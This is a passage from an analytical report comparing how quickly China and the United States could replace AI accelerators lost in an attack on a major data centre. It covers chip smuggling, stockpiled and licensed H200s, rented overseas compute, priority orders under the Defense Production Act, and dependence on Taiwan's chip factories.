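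The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026) reports that investigators found a rack of 72 Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre associated with a former Megaspeed executive. The rack's manufacturer, Gigabyte of Taiwan, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received it as a sample in late 2025. Gigabyte says it had every export permit it needed and a signed promise not to resell, but both safeguards depend on what the buyer does after delivery.

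Customs statistics give a rough idea of the traffic through Malaysia. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* compares Chinese and Malaysian records for 2024 and 2025. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $17,700 per H100e, the price in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, or 28% of Epoch's smuggling estimate for those two years.

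The gap doesn't prove smuggling, because two countries' trade records often disagree, for example when one leaves out goods that pass through a free-trade zone, and not every server contains AI chips. But if the servers behind the gap did contain smuggled accelerators, Chinese customs officers recorded them and let them in. China's own border controls would then not stop smuggled replacements from entering after an attack.

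The shipments C4ADS identified individually are tiny by comparison. It found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million diverted through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought 56 restricted chips for $1.7 million in about six months. These chips were part of larger contracts that went through little-known suppliers. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade because it counted only chips explicitly named in the records.

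Seizures are small too. Malaysian customs officers intercepted 30 servers worth about $12 million at Kuala Lumpur airport in October 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that the officers link the same network to at least five cases worth over $25 million. At the Super Micro price, the chips Epoch estimates were smuggled in 2025 would be worth about $8.5 billion, over 300 times the value of those cases. Cutting off a large buyer, such as the sham company in the Super Micro case, reduces smuggling far more than border checks at this rate, which hardly affect the volume.

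### From a total to a monthly flow

An operator replacing a lost cluster needs to know how many chips will arrive each month. Dividing Epoch's yearly estimates by twelve gives a monthly average.

| Year | Smuggled chips | H100e | 90% interval | H100e per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 | 64,000–419,000 | 13,000 |
| 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 | 189,000–1,289,000 | 40,000 |

Smuggled computing power tripled from 2024 to 2025, while the number of smuggled chips rose by two-thirds. Most of the remaining growth came from the switch to more powerful Blackwell chips.

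The flow of smuggled chips in 2026 is harder to judge. Prosecutors have disrupted the largest known scheme, and Megaspeed is under close scrutiny. Epoch thinks such disruptions may have reduced the flow. But black-market prices have risen steeply, and smugglers can now get newer Blackwells. ChinaTalk's lower estimate for 2025 averages 26,000 H100e a month. A reasonable estimate for late 2026 is 30,000 a month, though anything from 10,000 to 60,000 would fit the evidence. At 30,000 a month, smuggled chips would replace Ulanqab's 123,000 H100e in about four months if all of them went there.

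That rate may not last through the winter. After the new American rule took effect on 19 November, Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, according to The Rakyat Post. Smugglers could keep moving servers already in the region, but they would soon need to buy through other countries.

### Could smugglers deliver more after a loss?

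The evidence on how elastic smuggling is, meaning how much more arrives when buyers will pay more, points in both directions.

Smugglers responded quickly in 2025. The Financial Times found that more than $1 billion worth of restricted chips reached Chinese buyers between April and July, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. Epoch converts this into about 44,000 H100e, mostly from B200s. One Hong Kong importer traded $8.7 million of chips on a single day in March 2025, probably to get ahead of the controls, according to Tom's Hardware's *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (2026). Reselling controlled chips is legal inside China, and the state could pay almost any price. Smuggling 30,000 H100e a month would take under 2% of what Epoch expects Nvidia to ship in 2026, and doubling that would take less than 4%.

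Prices suggest that smuggling can't increase rapidly. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites a source who said that a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan ($900,000) on the mainland in late October, about three times as much as a year earlier. If smugglers could easily bring in more chips, competition among them should have kept the price from tripling. But the price doesn't show whether they brought in more or less than in 2025, because demand for AI computing also grew rapidly.

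Large orders also attract attention. Epoch describes a $120 million purchase for a Chinese appliance maker that was large enough to trigger a compulsory inspection by Nvidia staff. Refilling Ulanqab with H200s would take about 15,400 servers and cost $14 billion at the October price, more than 100 times as much as that order. Smugglers would have to split the purchase among many front companies, each with a plausible reason to buy servers, and then wait for delivery. After an attack, American officials would be looking for such orders.

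If smuggling continued at 30,000 H100e a month after the loss, it would bring in 180,000 over six months. If smugglers increased the monthly flow evenly by two-thirds over a year, as they did with the number of chips in 2025, they would deliver an extra 30,000 in the first six months. If they tripled it over a year, the extra would be 90,000, about three-quarters of Ulanqab. A crackdown that cut the flow to 10,000 a month would reduce the six-month total by 120,000.

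Smuggling therefore looks unlikely to grow much in the first few months, but it could grow more over a year or longer. The main exception would be servers that Chinese firms or their partners already control in Southeast Asia, which their owners could ship or fly to China without ordering from Nvidia or waiting for a factory. In 2025, Malaysia began requiring permits for the export and transit of high-performance American AI chips, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). But The Rakyat Post reports that the Malaysian government admits it lacks specific laws against physically re-exporting chips. Moving even a tenth of the computing power that Chinese firms rent abroad would nearly replace Ulanqab's.

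### Chips bought before each ban

Most of the accelerators that Chinese firms bought legally before each ban are in use in data centres, although they are often called a stockpile. H20s account for about half of the 460,000 H100e in ChinaTalk's count of legal imports, and A800s, H800s and other purchases make up the remaining 236,000.

Epoch estimates that the H20s were worth almost $18 billion, or about $80,000 per H100e. That is more than four times the price of the servers in the Super Micro case. Buyers paid so much mainly because H20s were legal and have the fast memory that inference needs.

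Only an idle chip can replace a destroyed one without taking capacity from another user. Nobody seems to have published a count of idle A800s, H800s or H20s in China. In an estimate for ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino assumed that only about 20% of the country's fleet is working at any moment. The idle chips are less useful as a reserve than that figure might suggest, because chatbot providers need spare chips for their busiest hours, and chips that sit idle at night across many buildings can't take over a large training run. Some inference work could move to them, which would free better chips for the project that lost its accelerators.

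The state could also move working Nvidia chips to the struck project. At the end of 2025, China had about 900,000 H100e of legal and smuggled foreign chips, excluding H20s, which are too weak for most large training runs. Replacing 123,000 H100e would take roughly a seventh of that stock.

Collecting these chips would be slow. One grey-market vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. At 300 H100s per buyer, officials would have to take chips from more than 400 sites to match the computing power Ulanqab had. Taking a few large clusters from companies such as ByteDance or Alibaba would work much better, if those clusters contained suitable chips. A800s and H800s would be less useful as replacements than their arithmetic rate implies, because Nvidia slowed the links between chips to comply with the 2022 rule.

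The US government could do little to stop such a transfer because the chips are already in China, but moving them would not reduce the country's total loss.

### H200s licensed by Washington and held back by Beijing

The United States cleared ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each in 2026, or 750,000 in total, according to Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200*. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (2026) gives the limit as 100,000 per company, which would raise the total to 1 million if it applied to all ten. An H200 counts as one H100e, so either total is close to Huawei's entire output for the year.

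Few H200 chips reached China in the first half of 2026. Nvidia had hoped to deliver 40,000 to 80,000 from existing stock by mid-February, according to Reuters' *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid-February* (2025), but by May it had delivered none. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong, according to Quaggin's *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (2026).

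By then Beijing was the main obstacle. Chinese officials wanted companies to use domestic chips, particularly for inference. They were also reportedly worried about hidden vulnerabilities, because the H200s had to pass through American territory so that Washington could collect a 25% tariff. The Information reported in July that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total, for training.

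Some H200s have arrived since. BGR reported that Tencent and ByteDance each received 10,000 in August, on condition that they use them only in Hong Kong. CNA's sources said in November that several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 and that China had let some chips into the country. Two of the sources said about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

The figure of 600,000 H200s is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-family chips to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At an illustrative $30,000 per chip, that would pay for 80,000 H200s, whereas 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Kessler's testimony suggests that the chips can't have been in Hong Kong before mid-July, so earlier sales don't explain the difference.

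Sales through intermediaries might explain the gap between the 600,000 and 80,000 figures. The American licences let Chinese companies buy from intermediaries as well as from Nvidia, and Nvidia may record those sales under another country or not yet count them as sales. The two anonymous sources may also have been wrong. The 600,000 figure is best treated as a high case and the 80,000 figure as a low one. The difference matters because 80,000 H200s would replace only two-thirds of Ulanqab.

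On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of this family to China and had left them out of its sales forecast, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. As of December 2026, licensed sales therefore add nothing to China's monthly supply except any chips Beijing releases from Hong Kong.

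That stock would be the fastest replacement available to China after an attack. The chips are already on Chinese territory, so Washington could not block them by withdrawing licences. Beijing could approve their import within a day and decide who received them. Nvidia planned its first deliveries as modules of eight chips. If the chips in Hong Kong are also in modules that have not been installed in servers, a server maker would still have to build them into machines. The wait would probably be weeks rather than months. A laboratory that had lost Nvidia chips could keep using its existing software.

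Beijing would probably fear hidden vulnerabilities more after an American attack. But it could put the H200s in commercial data centres and move other Nvidia chips from those centres to the struck project.

China can use this reserve only once. If Beijing let the chips in for ordinary use in peacetime, they would join China's installed compute and no longer be spare. By refusing to import them, China has ended up with something close to an emergency stockpile, though nothing suggests that it intended to.

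Chinese buyers can still order weaker Nvidia products that need no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards for about $11,400 each, but Nvidia told partners they might get only 5 to 10% of what they asked for, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. For those three companies, that would be about 150,000 to 300,000 cards. Commercial shipments should begin in early 2027, according to UA.News' *ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent order $35bn in Nvidia cards*.

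The buyers want the cards mainly for inference, since Nvidia doesn't design them, as it does H200s, to work together in large numbers. The cards could take over chatbot work from better chips, but they couldn't replace a training cluster by themselves. In a crisis, Washington could ban them as quickly as it banned the H20.

### Computing power rented abroad

Chinese firms rent 1 to 1.2 million H100e outside China, according to ChinaTalk. Most renting is done over a network, but in March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of training data, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Fortune (2025). They planned to train models in Malaysian data centres and bring the finished models home.

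An attack on a data centre in China would not damage the machines that Chinese firms rent abroad. These machines are also suitable for training, because they include the Nvidia chips that China may not import. Until November 2026, an operator that lost its data centre in Ulanqab could have asked a foreign data centre for more capacity, or taken over capacity that another Chinese firm was already renting. The second option would have been very quick, because it required a new contract and a copy of the data but no new hardware.

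Firms widely believed this was legal, but BIS now claims that renting to Chinese companies has been illegal since its October 2023 rule, according to National Law Review. The claim lets BIS threaten data centre operators over past rentals. Operators that were serving Chinese companies above the new rule's threshold before it came out have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions", according to Morrison Foerster. The deadline is 17 February 2027.

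Washington could act before then if a crisis broke out. BIS can impose a licence requirement on a particular company just by notifying it, and the new rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts using them for Chinese customers, according to National Law Review. A data centre could then cut off a Chinese customer within hours by closing its accounts.

Foreign operators could ignore such an order, and courts might eventually find that BIS had exceeded its powers. Most operators would probably obey anyway, because they need Nvidia's next generation of chips more than they need any one customer. Host governments seem willing to help. Malaysia has told operators that use advanced chips to follow the American rule, according to The Rakyat Post. Before the rule came out, Nvidia had already told data centres to get at least 51% of their business from non-Chinese companies,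 according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*.

Some rented capacity would survive. A data centre may still provide Chinese companies with the equivalent of about 760 H100s without a licence, as long as it doesn't share work with other sites. Spreading a cluster the size of Ulanqab over 160 such sites would rule out a single large training run, but the sites could still run chatbots. Other customers might hide behind companies registered elsewhere, although data centres now have to check who owns their customers. Chinese firms may also rent capacity inside the United States for now, but Washington could end that more easily than the other arrangements.

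China may lose even more future growth than existing capacity under the rule. The investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). At the Super Micro price, that would buy 2.5 to 3.5 million H100e, two to three times everything Chinese firms rent now. China's share is smaller, because some of the lost sales were meant for non-Chinese customers in the five countries where Nvidia's exports now need a licence. However, newer chips cost less per H100e, so the same revenue would buy more computing power.

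Renting is therefore the easiest way to replace computing power in peacetime, but the least dependable in a confrontation with the United States. If Washington cut off all rentals after an attack on Ulanqab, China would lose eight to ten times as much computing power to the cut-off as to the attack. Companies that had been renting abroad would have to move their work to China, where they would compete with the operator that was attacked for Ascends, smuggled chips and the H200s in Hong Kong.

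## What the United States would draw on to replace its own losses

Data centres in the United States receive about 2 million H100e of new accelerators a month in late 2026, more than Colossus 2 contains. But other customers have already ordered nearly all of these chips, so the owner of a destroyed cluster could replace it quickly only by taking another buyer's place in the queue. Almost all of the chips pass through factories in Taiwan, so if the United States lost access to Taiwan at the same time, its supply of new accelerators could fall by about 90%.

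### How much new computing power arrives

Most of this supply comes from Nvidia. Epoch AI expects the company to ship 5.9 million accelerators in 2026, up from 4.5 million in 2025. The 2026 chips are equivalent to 23 million H100e, or 1.9 million a month. The pace at the end of the year is probably higher than this average, since Nvidia's data-centre revenue is growing. It rose by 21% between the company's last two quarters, to $107.6 billion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

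Google gets most of its own accelerators, called tensor processing units (TPUs), through the American chip company Broadcom. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026. Their combined computing power was 2 million H100e, or about 670,000 H100e a month, twice as much as in the second quarter. Broadcom expects its AI chip revenue to rise by another 30% in its next quarter, to $21.7 billion, according to Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026). That figure also covers networking chips and accelerators for other customers, including OpenAI. Broadcom has begun to ship OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*.

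Nvidia's chips and Google's TPUs together total about 2.6 million H100e a month. The United States receives 72 to 78% of that, or 1.9 to 2.0 million. Two million a month is a cautious working figure because it excludes Amazon's Trainium chips, AMD's Instinct chips and smaller programmes at Meta and Microsoft.

American companies also own many of the AI accelerators in other countries. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. A company that lost a site in Georgia could move some of its work to its own data centres in Europe without needing a licence. The accelerators there are already in use, so the company would have to stop other work to make room.

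### Sold before they are made

Replacing Colossus 2's 1,475,000 H100e would take about 590,000 Blackwell chips at 2.5 H100e each. They would cost roughly $24 billion at Epoch's figure of $40,000 for a B300, the newest Blackwell. Five American companies alone plan to invest almost $700 billion in 2026, mostly in AI infrastructure, according to the Center for a New American Security's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026). Colossus 2's owner could probably find the money, but it would have trouble finding a seller with unsold chips.

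Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2026 that the company would sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and still be unable to meet demand. The Institute for Progress cites this in *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study of whether exports to China take chips away from American buyers. The study also reports that Amazon expected to have committed nearly all its Trainium3 supply by mid-2026. Google was so short of TPUs that even its eight-year-old ones were fully in use.

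The factories that make the parts are also short of capacity. In November 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said that demand for its 3 nm wafers was three times what it could make. According to CNAS, TSMC has since run these lines at or above their planned capacity, partly by delaying maintenance, and customers have booked its 2 nm lines through 2028. Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron have sold all the HBM they can make in 2026. Micron said in December 2025 that it could meet only half to two-thirds of its customers' demand for memory.

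Sources disagree about which input is scarcest. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* finds that packaging and HBM, not logic dies, were the bottlenecks of 2025. By May 2026, CNAS considered logic wafers one of the tightest limits and packaging a lesser problem. It notes, though, that a packaging shortage had led analysts to cut their forecast of Google's 2026 TPU production from 4 million to 3 million. Both accounts can be right, because TSMC expanded its packaging faster than its wafer output. A packaging line is also easier to add than a wafer fab, which takes two to four years to build. Wafers and memory are therefore more likely than packaging to limit American supply in 2027.

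Offering more money would help only a little. Some buyers have already offered TSMC twice the usual price, and CNAS reports that long-term contracts often make extra capacity unavailable at any price. TSMC also reserves wafers for reliable customers such as Apple, even when others would pay more. Nvidia and Broadcom reportedly asked for more wafers and were refused.

Nvidia's unsold H200s may be the only large stock of AI accelerators without a buyer. IFP put the stock at about 950,000 in March 2026, assuming Nvidia had sold none of the 700,000 it held in late 2025 or the 250,000 it had since made for China. By the estimates in the previous section, Chinese buyers have taken 80,000 to 600,000 H200s this year. If nobody else bought any, 350,000 to 870,000 would be left, enough to replace 24 to 59% of Colossus 2's computing power.

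The true number could easily be lower, because some American cloud companies may have wanted the stock. American purchases of H100s and H200s had almost stopped by the end of 2025, but the price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 to $4.00 an hour during that year. The number could also be higher, because Nvidia restarted production in March. H200s would still be the quickest partial replacement, although a site built for Blackwells could run fewer H100e of them because they need more electricity for the same arithmetic.

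### Which parts can change customers

A firm that wanted to replace its destroyed chips with newer ones would need parts that a supplier had intended for another customer. How quickly Nvidia could redirect those parts depends on how similar the other customer's chips are. The table uses IFP's descriptions.

| Accelerator | Logic process | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200 | 4 nm | HBM3E, 8 layers |
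| Nvidia B200 | 4 nm | HBM3E, 8 layers |
| AMD MI325X | 5 nm | HBM3E, 8 layers |
| Google TPU v7 | 3 nm | HBM3E, 8 layers |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 3 nm | HBM3E, 12 layers |
| Nvidia Rubin | 3 nm | HBM4 |

IFP distinguishes chips that use the same part from chips that only share factory equipment. The H200 and the B200 use the same memory stacks, six in an H200 and eight in a B200, so Nvidia can move stacks from one product to the other without any change by its suppliers. The memory for 100,000 H200s would equip 75,000 B200s, which IFP calculates would have 1.7 times the total computing power of the H200s. If Nvidia had made B200s with the memory it used for the 250,000 H200s of early 2026, it would have had about 425,000 H100e, or 29% of Colossus 2.

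Rubins would be harder to get. They use HBM4, which isn't interchangeable with the HBM3E in older chips, so SK Hynix and Micron would have to change what they make. Both companies use the same DRAM process for the two generations, but they plan production far ahead. TSMC's 4 nm and 3 nm lines share 85 to 90% of their equipment, so TSMC can convert capacity, but the new wafers would take about three months to process and would then need packaging.

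The United States, like China, could redirect wafers from phone chips to AI accelerators, but this supply is shrinking. SemiAnalysis, cited by IFP, estimates that AI uses about 60% of TSMC's 3 nm wafers in 2026 and will use 86% in 2027. TSMC was due to reach 140,000 to 200,000 3 nm wafer starts a month by the end of 2026. At that capacity, Apple, Qualcomm and other non-AI customers would get 56,000 to 80,000 wafers a month at the 2026 share, but only 20,000 to 28,000 at the 2027 share.

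How easily a company could replace a lost cluster also depends on which chips it uses. IFP notes that xAI, now SpaceXAI, relies almost exclusively on Nvidia, so the owner of the largest American site is one of the buyers with the fewest alternatives. Anthropic uses chips from several designers and could more easily cope with a delay at one of them. If officials offered SpaceXAI TPUs, its engineers would have to rewrite much of their training software before using them.

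### Moving a struck firm up the queue

Nvidia decides who gets its finished chips, so it could choose to put a customer that had been attacked ahead of others. In March 2026, when Beijing was slow to approve H200 imports, Nvidia quickly stopped making the chip and gave the TSMC capacity to Rubin, for which OpenAI, Google and others had firm orders. But helping one customer after an attack would delay several others, who have contracts and are just as valuable to Nvidia.

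The US government could get replacement accelerators first by using the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put orders that serve national defence ahead of all others. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the export controls, also administers these priorities for industrial goods. Once an official rates an order, the supplier must accept it, deliver it before unrated orders if the dates conflict, and place rated orders for the parts it needs. Of the two ratings, DX takes precedence over DO. The supplier may not charge extra for a rated order, and the act protects it from claims by customers whose deliveries arrive late as a result.

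The Covid-19 pandemic is a good precedent for what happens to the other customers. In late 2020, the government used rated orders to secure factory time for vaccines. The contract manufacturer Catalent had to cancel production slots for Tepezza, a drug for a thyroid-related eye disease. Horizon Therapeutics, which owned the drug, could not resume normal supply until spring 2021. The ratings reordered production within weeks but added no capacity, so some of the factory time gained for vaccines came from a drug that other patients needed.

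Using the Defense Production Act to rebuild a private AI cluster would be harder to justify than using it for vaccines, which the government was buying itself. The act's definition of national defence includes restoring critical infrastructure, and officials could probably apply that to a data centre after a foreign attack. Rival companies would object to giving up chips so that a competitor could recover. Most of the act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them every few years.

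Officials could reduce these conflicts by starting with exports. About a quarter of the output of Nvidia and Google's TPU programme, roughly 650,000 H100e a month, goes to data centres outside the United States. Redirecting all of it would replace 44% of Colossus 2 each month without taking chips from domestic sites. However, some of the foreign sites belong to American companies, and CNAS argues that these companies need data centres in allied countries because they can't build enough at home. Redirecting some of these exports for a few months is more plausible than stopping them altogether.

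American priority orders don't bind TSMC's factories in Taiwan or SK Hynix's in South Korea. This would matter little at first, because Nvidia is an American company and has already contracted for the parts. Its commitments to suppliers reached $390 billion in October 2026, more than triple the total six months earlier. Suppliers are due to deliver $69 billion of this by late January 2027 and $203 billion in the following year. A priority order to Nvidia could therefore redirect chips that its suppliers are already making.

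Installing replacement chips would probably take less time than getting them. Tom's Hardware reports that large cloud companies needed about a month to bring Nvidia's new Rubin systems into operation, half as long as for the previous generation. Those companies already had buildings with power and cooling, which a firm whose buildings were struck might have to find elsewhere.

### Dependence on Taiwan and South Korea

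Companies can buy AI chips designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon or AMD, but TSMC manufactures most of them. TSMC has almost 90% of the world's leading-edge chipmaking capacity, according to IFP, and nearly all major American AI chips use its Chip-on-Wafer-on-Substrate (CoWoS) packaging technology. Insurance Journal (2026) gives Taiwan a lower share, 62% of the most advanced logic chips. The sources probably define "advanced" differently, and the higher figure is closer to the truth for AI accelerators.

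Trade statistics understate this dependence on Taiwan. The United States imported $159 billion of data-centre equipment from Taiwan in 2025, $142 billion from Mexico and $86 billion from Vietnam, according to *America's AI Boom Has a Trade Policy Blind Spot*, an analysis by the advocacy group Coalition for Prosperous America. But a server assembled in Mexico usually contains accelerators from Taiwan. CSIS's *The Impact of Tariffs on the AI Data Center Buildout* also notes that many chips enter the country inside other products.

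Epoch AI has also estimated that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. That estimate does not carry over to AI accelerators, because Epoch traced chips of all kinds through each country's economy, and China's factories use a great many of them. For accelerators, the United States is probably more exposed, because Huawei now gets its logic dies from SMIC, while Nvidia would lose its main factory.

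Memory is a second weak point. SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the world's HBM in South Korea, and their American competitor Micron makes much of its memory in Taiwan. SK Hynix also relies on TSMC for the base dies of its HBM4, so losing Taiwan would delay memory for Rubins even if every Korean factory kept running. HBM3E, which Blackwells use, doesn't need base dies from TSMC.

### What factories outside Taiwan could supply

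TSMC's first fab in Arizona could make a large number of logic dies. It has produced 4 nm chips in volume since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment in Arizona*. TSMC says that the whole campus will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. A wafer has room for about 64 dies of 800 mm². At an illustrative yield of 65%, each wafer would supply dies for about 21 B200s, or 52 H100e. If the first fab devoted 10,000 wafers a month to Blackwells, it would make enough dies each month for about 520,000 H100e.

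Other customers already have claims on those wafers, but officials could override them with rated orders because the fab is in the United States. Packaging is the main difficulty. In 2025, TrendForce cited a report that TSMC would not break ground on its first packaging plant in Arizona before the third quarter of 2026. The plant was to specialise in stacking dies vertically, so CoWoS would still depend on Taiwan. TSMC is building one of the world's largest packaging sites in Chiayi, in southern Taiwan, according to Morningstar's *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (2026).

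Some packaging capacity exists outside Taiwan. The American company Amkor has plants in South Korea, and Intel offers a competing technology called EMIB. It is very uncertain how many Blackwells they could assemble at short notice, because a different packaging method requires a redesigned package and months of tests. If plants outside Taiwan could package 5% of the accelerators Nvidia now ships, they would finish about 25,000 B200s a month, or 61,000 H100e, roughly what Huawei makes. At 20%, they would finish about 246,000 H100e a month. The Arizona fab would produce more dies than those plants could package in either case, and could store the rest until packaging caught up.

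Both scenarios fall far below the usual 2 million a month. Replacing a loss the size of Colossus 2 would then take six months to two years, even if no other American firm received any new chips.

The outlook for 2027 is only slightly better. Workers are installing machines in TSMC's second Arizona fab, and Wei told investors in October 2026 that it would start producing 3 nm chips in the third quarter of 2027, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC brings its most advanced chipmaking node to the US yet* forecasts only limited volumes that year. Because the chips also take time to process, the fab could supply few Rubins or new TPUs before 2028, and those would need packaging too.

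Samsung and Intel could supply very few additional logic chips in that time. Both make advanced chips outside Taiwan, but Nvidia and Google have designed their main accelerators for TSMC's processes. Moving a design to another company's process means laying out the chip again, making new masks and testing the result, which usually takes more than a year. Samsung and Intel could supply more if the crisis lasted into 2028, or if designers had already prepared versions of their chips for Samsung's or Intel's processes.

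TSMC is expanding in the United States, though Taiwan remains its centre. It plans 13 new wafer and packaging plants in Taiwan over the next few years and five or six abroad, according to the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Once TSMC completes all the fabs it has announced in Arizona, the state should have about 30% of the company's capacity for 2 nm and more advanced chips. CSIS thinks expanding leading-edge production in the United States may take until the end of the decade. Customers have reportedly booked the first four Arizona fabs in full, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes 2H27 3nm Mass Production at Arizona Fab 2* (2026), so these plants will have little spare capacity in peacetime.

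If fighting also stopped production in South Korea, HBM supply would become an obstacle as well as packaging. Micron would be the only large HBM supplier left, and its Taiwanese factories would be out of reach. American firms could then finish accelerators only while stocks of HBM lasted.

### How long Taiwanese output would take to return

The wait would depend on whether the factories survived. A blockade could stop production without damaging them, because fabs need a constant supply of electricity, gases and chemicals. Restarting would involve checking thousands of machines and discarding partly processed wafers. Interruptions are expensive even at a single plant. Monica Chen of the trade paper DIGITIMES reports that a gas outage cut sharply into the Arizona fab's profits in the third quarter of 2025. After a restart, new wafers would need about three months of processing before packaging,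 so the first new accelerators would probably appear four or more months after the fabs resumed work.

Replacing destroyed fabs would take roughly three to five years. CNAS estimates that construction takes two to four years. After workers install the machines, qualifying the production lines and raising output can take up to another year, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab, Eyes 3Q26 Tool Install* (2025). In 2021, Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association estimated that replacing Taiwan's foundries elsewhere would take at least three years and $350 billion.

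These estimates could be too optimistic for a war. They assume that experienced engineers are available and that toolmakers can deliver, but every chipmaker would be ordering the same machines. The forum essay *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* says that much of TSMC's advantage reportedly lies in its engineers' knowledge, some of which only a few people hold. TSMC's staff in Arizona could preserve part of that knowledge, though the campus had only about 3,500 employees when the company announced its larger investment.

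During the first weeks, American firms would still receive accelerators that had already left Taiwan, including those in servers being assembled in Mexico. After that, they would depend on Nvidia's remaining H200s, any chips that packaging plants outside Taiwan could finish, and chips already running in other American data centres.

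## How many months a loss would cost each side

Replacing its largest documented AI cluster would take China about five weeks of new accelerators, while replacing Colossus 2 would take the United States about three. If both countries lost the same number of chips, China would need roughly 18 times as long as the United States to replace them. But if Taiwan's factories stopped too, the United States would probably take longer to replace its largest cluster than China would to replace its own.

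### Two measures of a loss

Let C be the computing power destroyed and F the country's monthly supply of new accelerators, both in H100e. Let a be the share of that supply that goes to the struck project. Then

Months of supply lost = C / F

Rebuild time = C / (a × F) + I, or B if B is longer

where I is the time it takes to install the last chips and B is the time it takes to get buildings and power working again.

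A government can shorten the project's wait by raising a, but this doesn't reduce the national loss, because other buyers then get fewer chips.

Both formulas assume a steady supply. If supply grows at a rate g per month, the wait for chips becomes

ln(1 + g × C / (a × F)) / g

According to Epoch AI, new AI computing capacity worldwide doubles every nine months, so g is about 0.077. At that rate, a one-month wait hardly changes, but a ten-month wait shrinks to a little over seven months. The steady-supply figures below therefore somewhat overstate the longest waits.

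### The same number of chips

Huawei is estimated to produce 880,000 H100e in 2026, or about 73,000 a month, so a loss of 100,000 H100e equals 1.4 months of its production. If the struck project received a quarter of that production, it would need 5.5 months to replace the loss. Nvidia ships about 1.9 million H100e a month worldwide and would make up the same loss in 1.6 days, or in just over six days with a quarter of its output.

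On these figures, Huawei would need 26 times as long as Nvidia to replace the same loss. Epoch AI finds that even at the extremes of its confidence intervals, Huawei's output reaches only 6% of Nvidia's. Huawei would then still need about 17 times as long.

The gap is far larger if Huawei can use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM). It could then make about 10,000 H100e a month, roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's output, and would need ten months to replace a loss of 100,000. If the project received only a quarter of Huawei's chips, replacing the loss would take more than three years.

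The ten-month figure is pessimistic for two reasons. It averages over a year in which the memory maker CXMT was only starting to produce HBM. If CXMT reaches its scheduled output by January 2027, the same loss would take about three and a half months to replace. The figure also leaves out the Ascend 950PR, which probably uses ordinary Chinese memory. Adding the planned 950PRs raises the supply to about 42,000 H100e a month and cuts the replacement time to 2.4 months. This is probably a better guide to what Huawei could sustain without foreign memory, though 950PRs would be a poor substitute in work that needs high bandwidth.

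Epoch AI expects Huawei to be making around 1 million H100e a year with Chinese HBM by 2028, and Nvidia nearly 100 million. At those rates, Huawei could replace 100,000 H100e in 1.2 months and Nvidia in about nine hours. China's wait would have become tolerable, even though Nvidia would still be making about 100 times as much as Huawei.

### Everything that reaches each country

National supply is a fairer measure than a single company's output. A Chinese project whose chips were destroyed could also get replacements from Cambricon, other domestic designers and smugglers, while an American project could not get all of Nvidia's output because part of it goes abroad.

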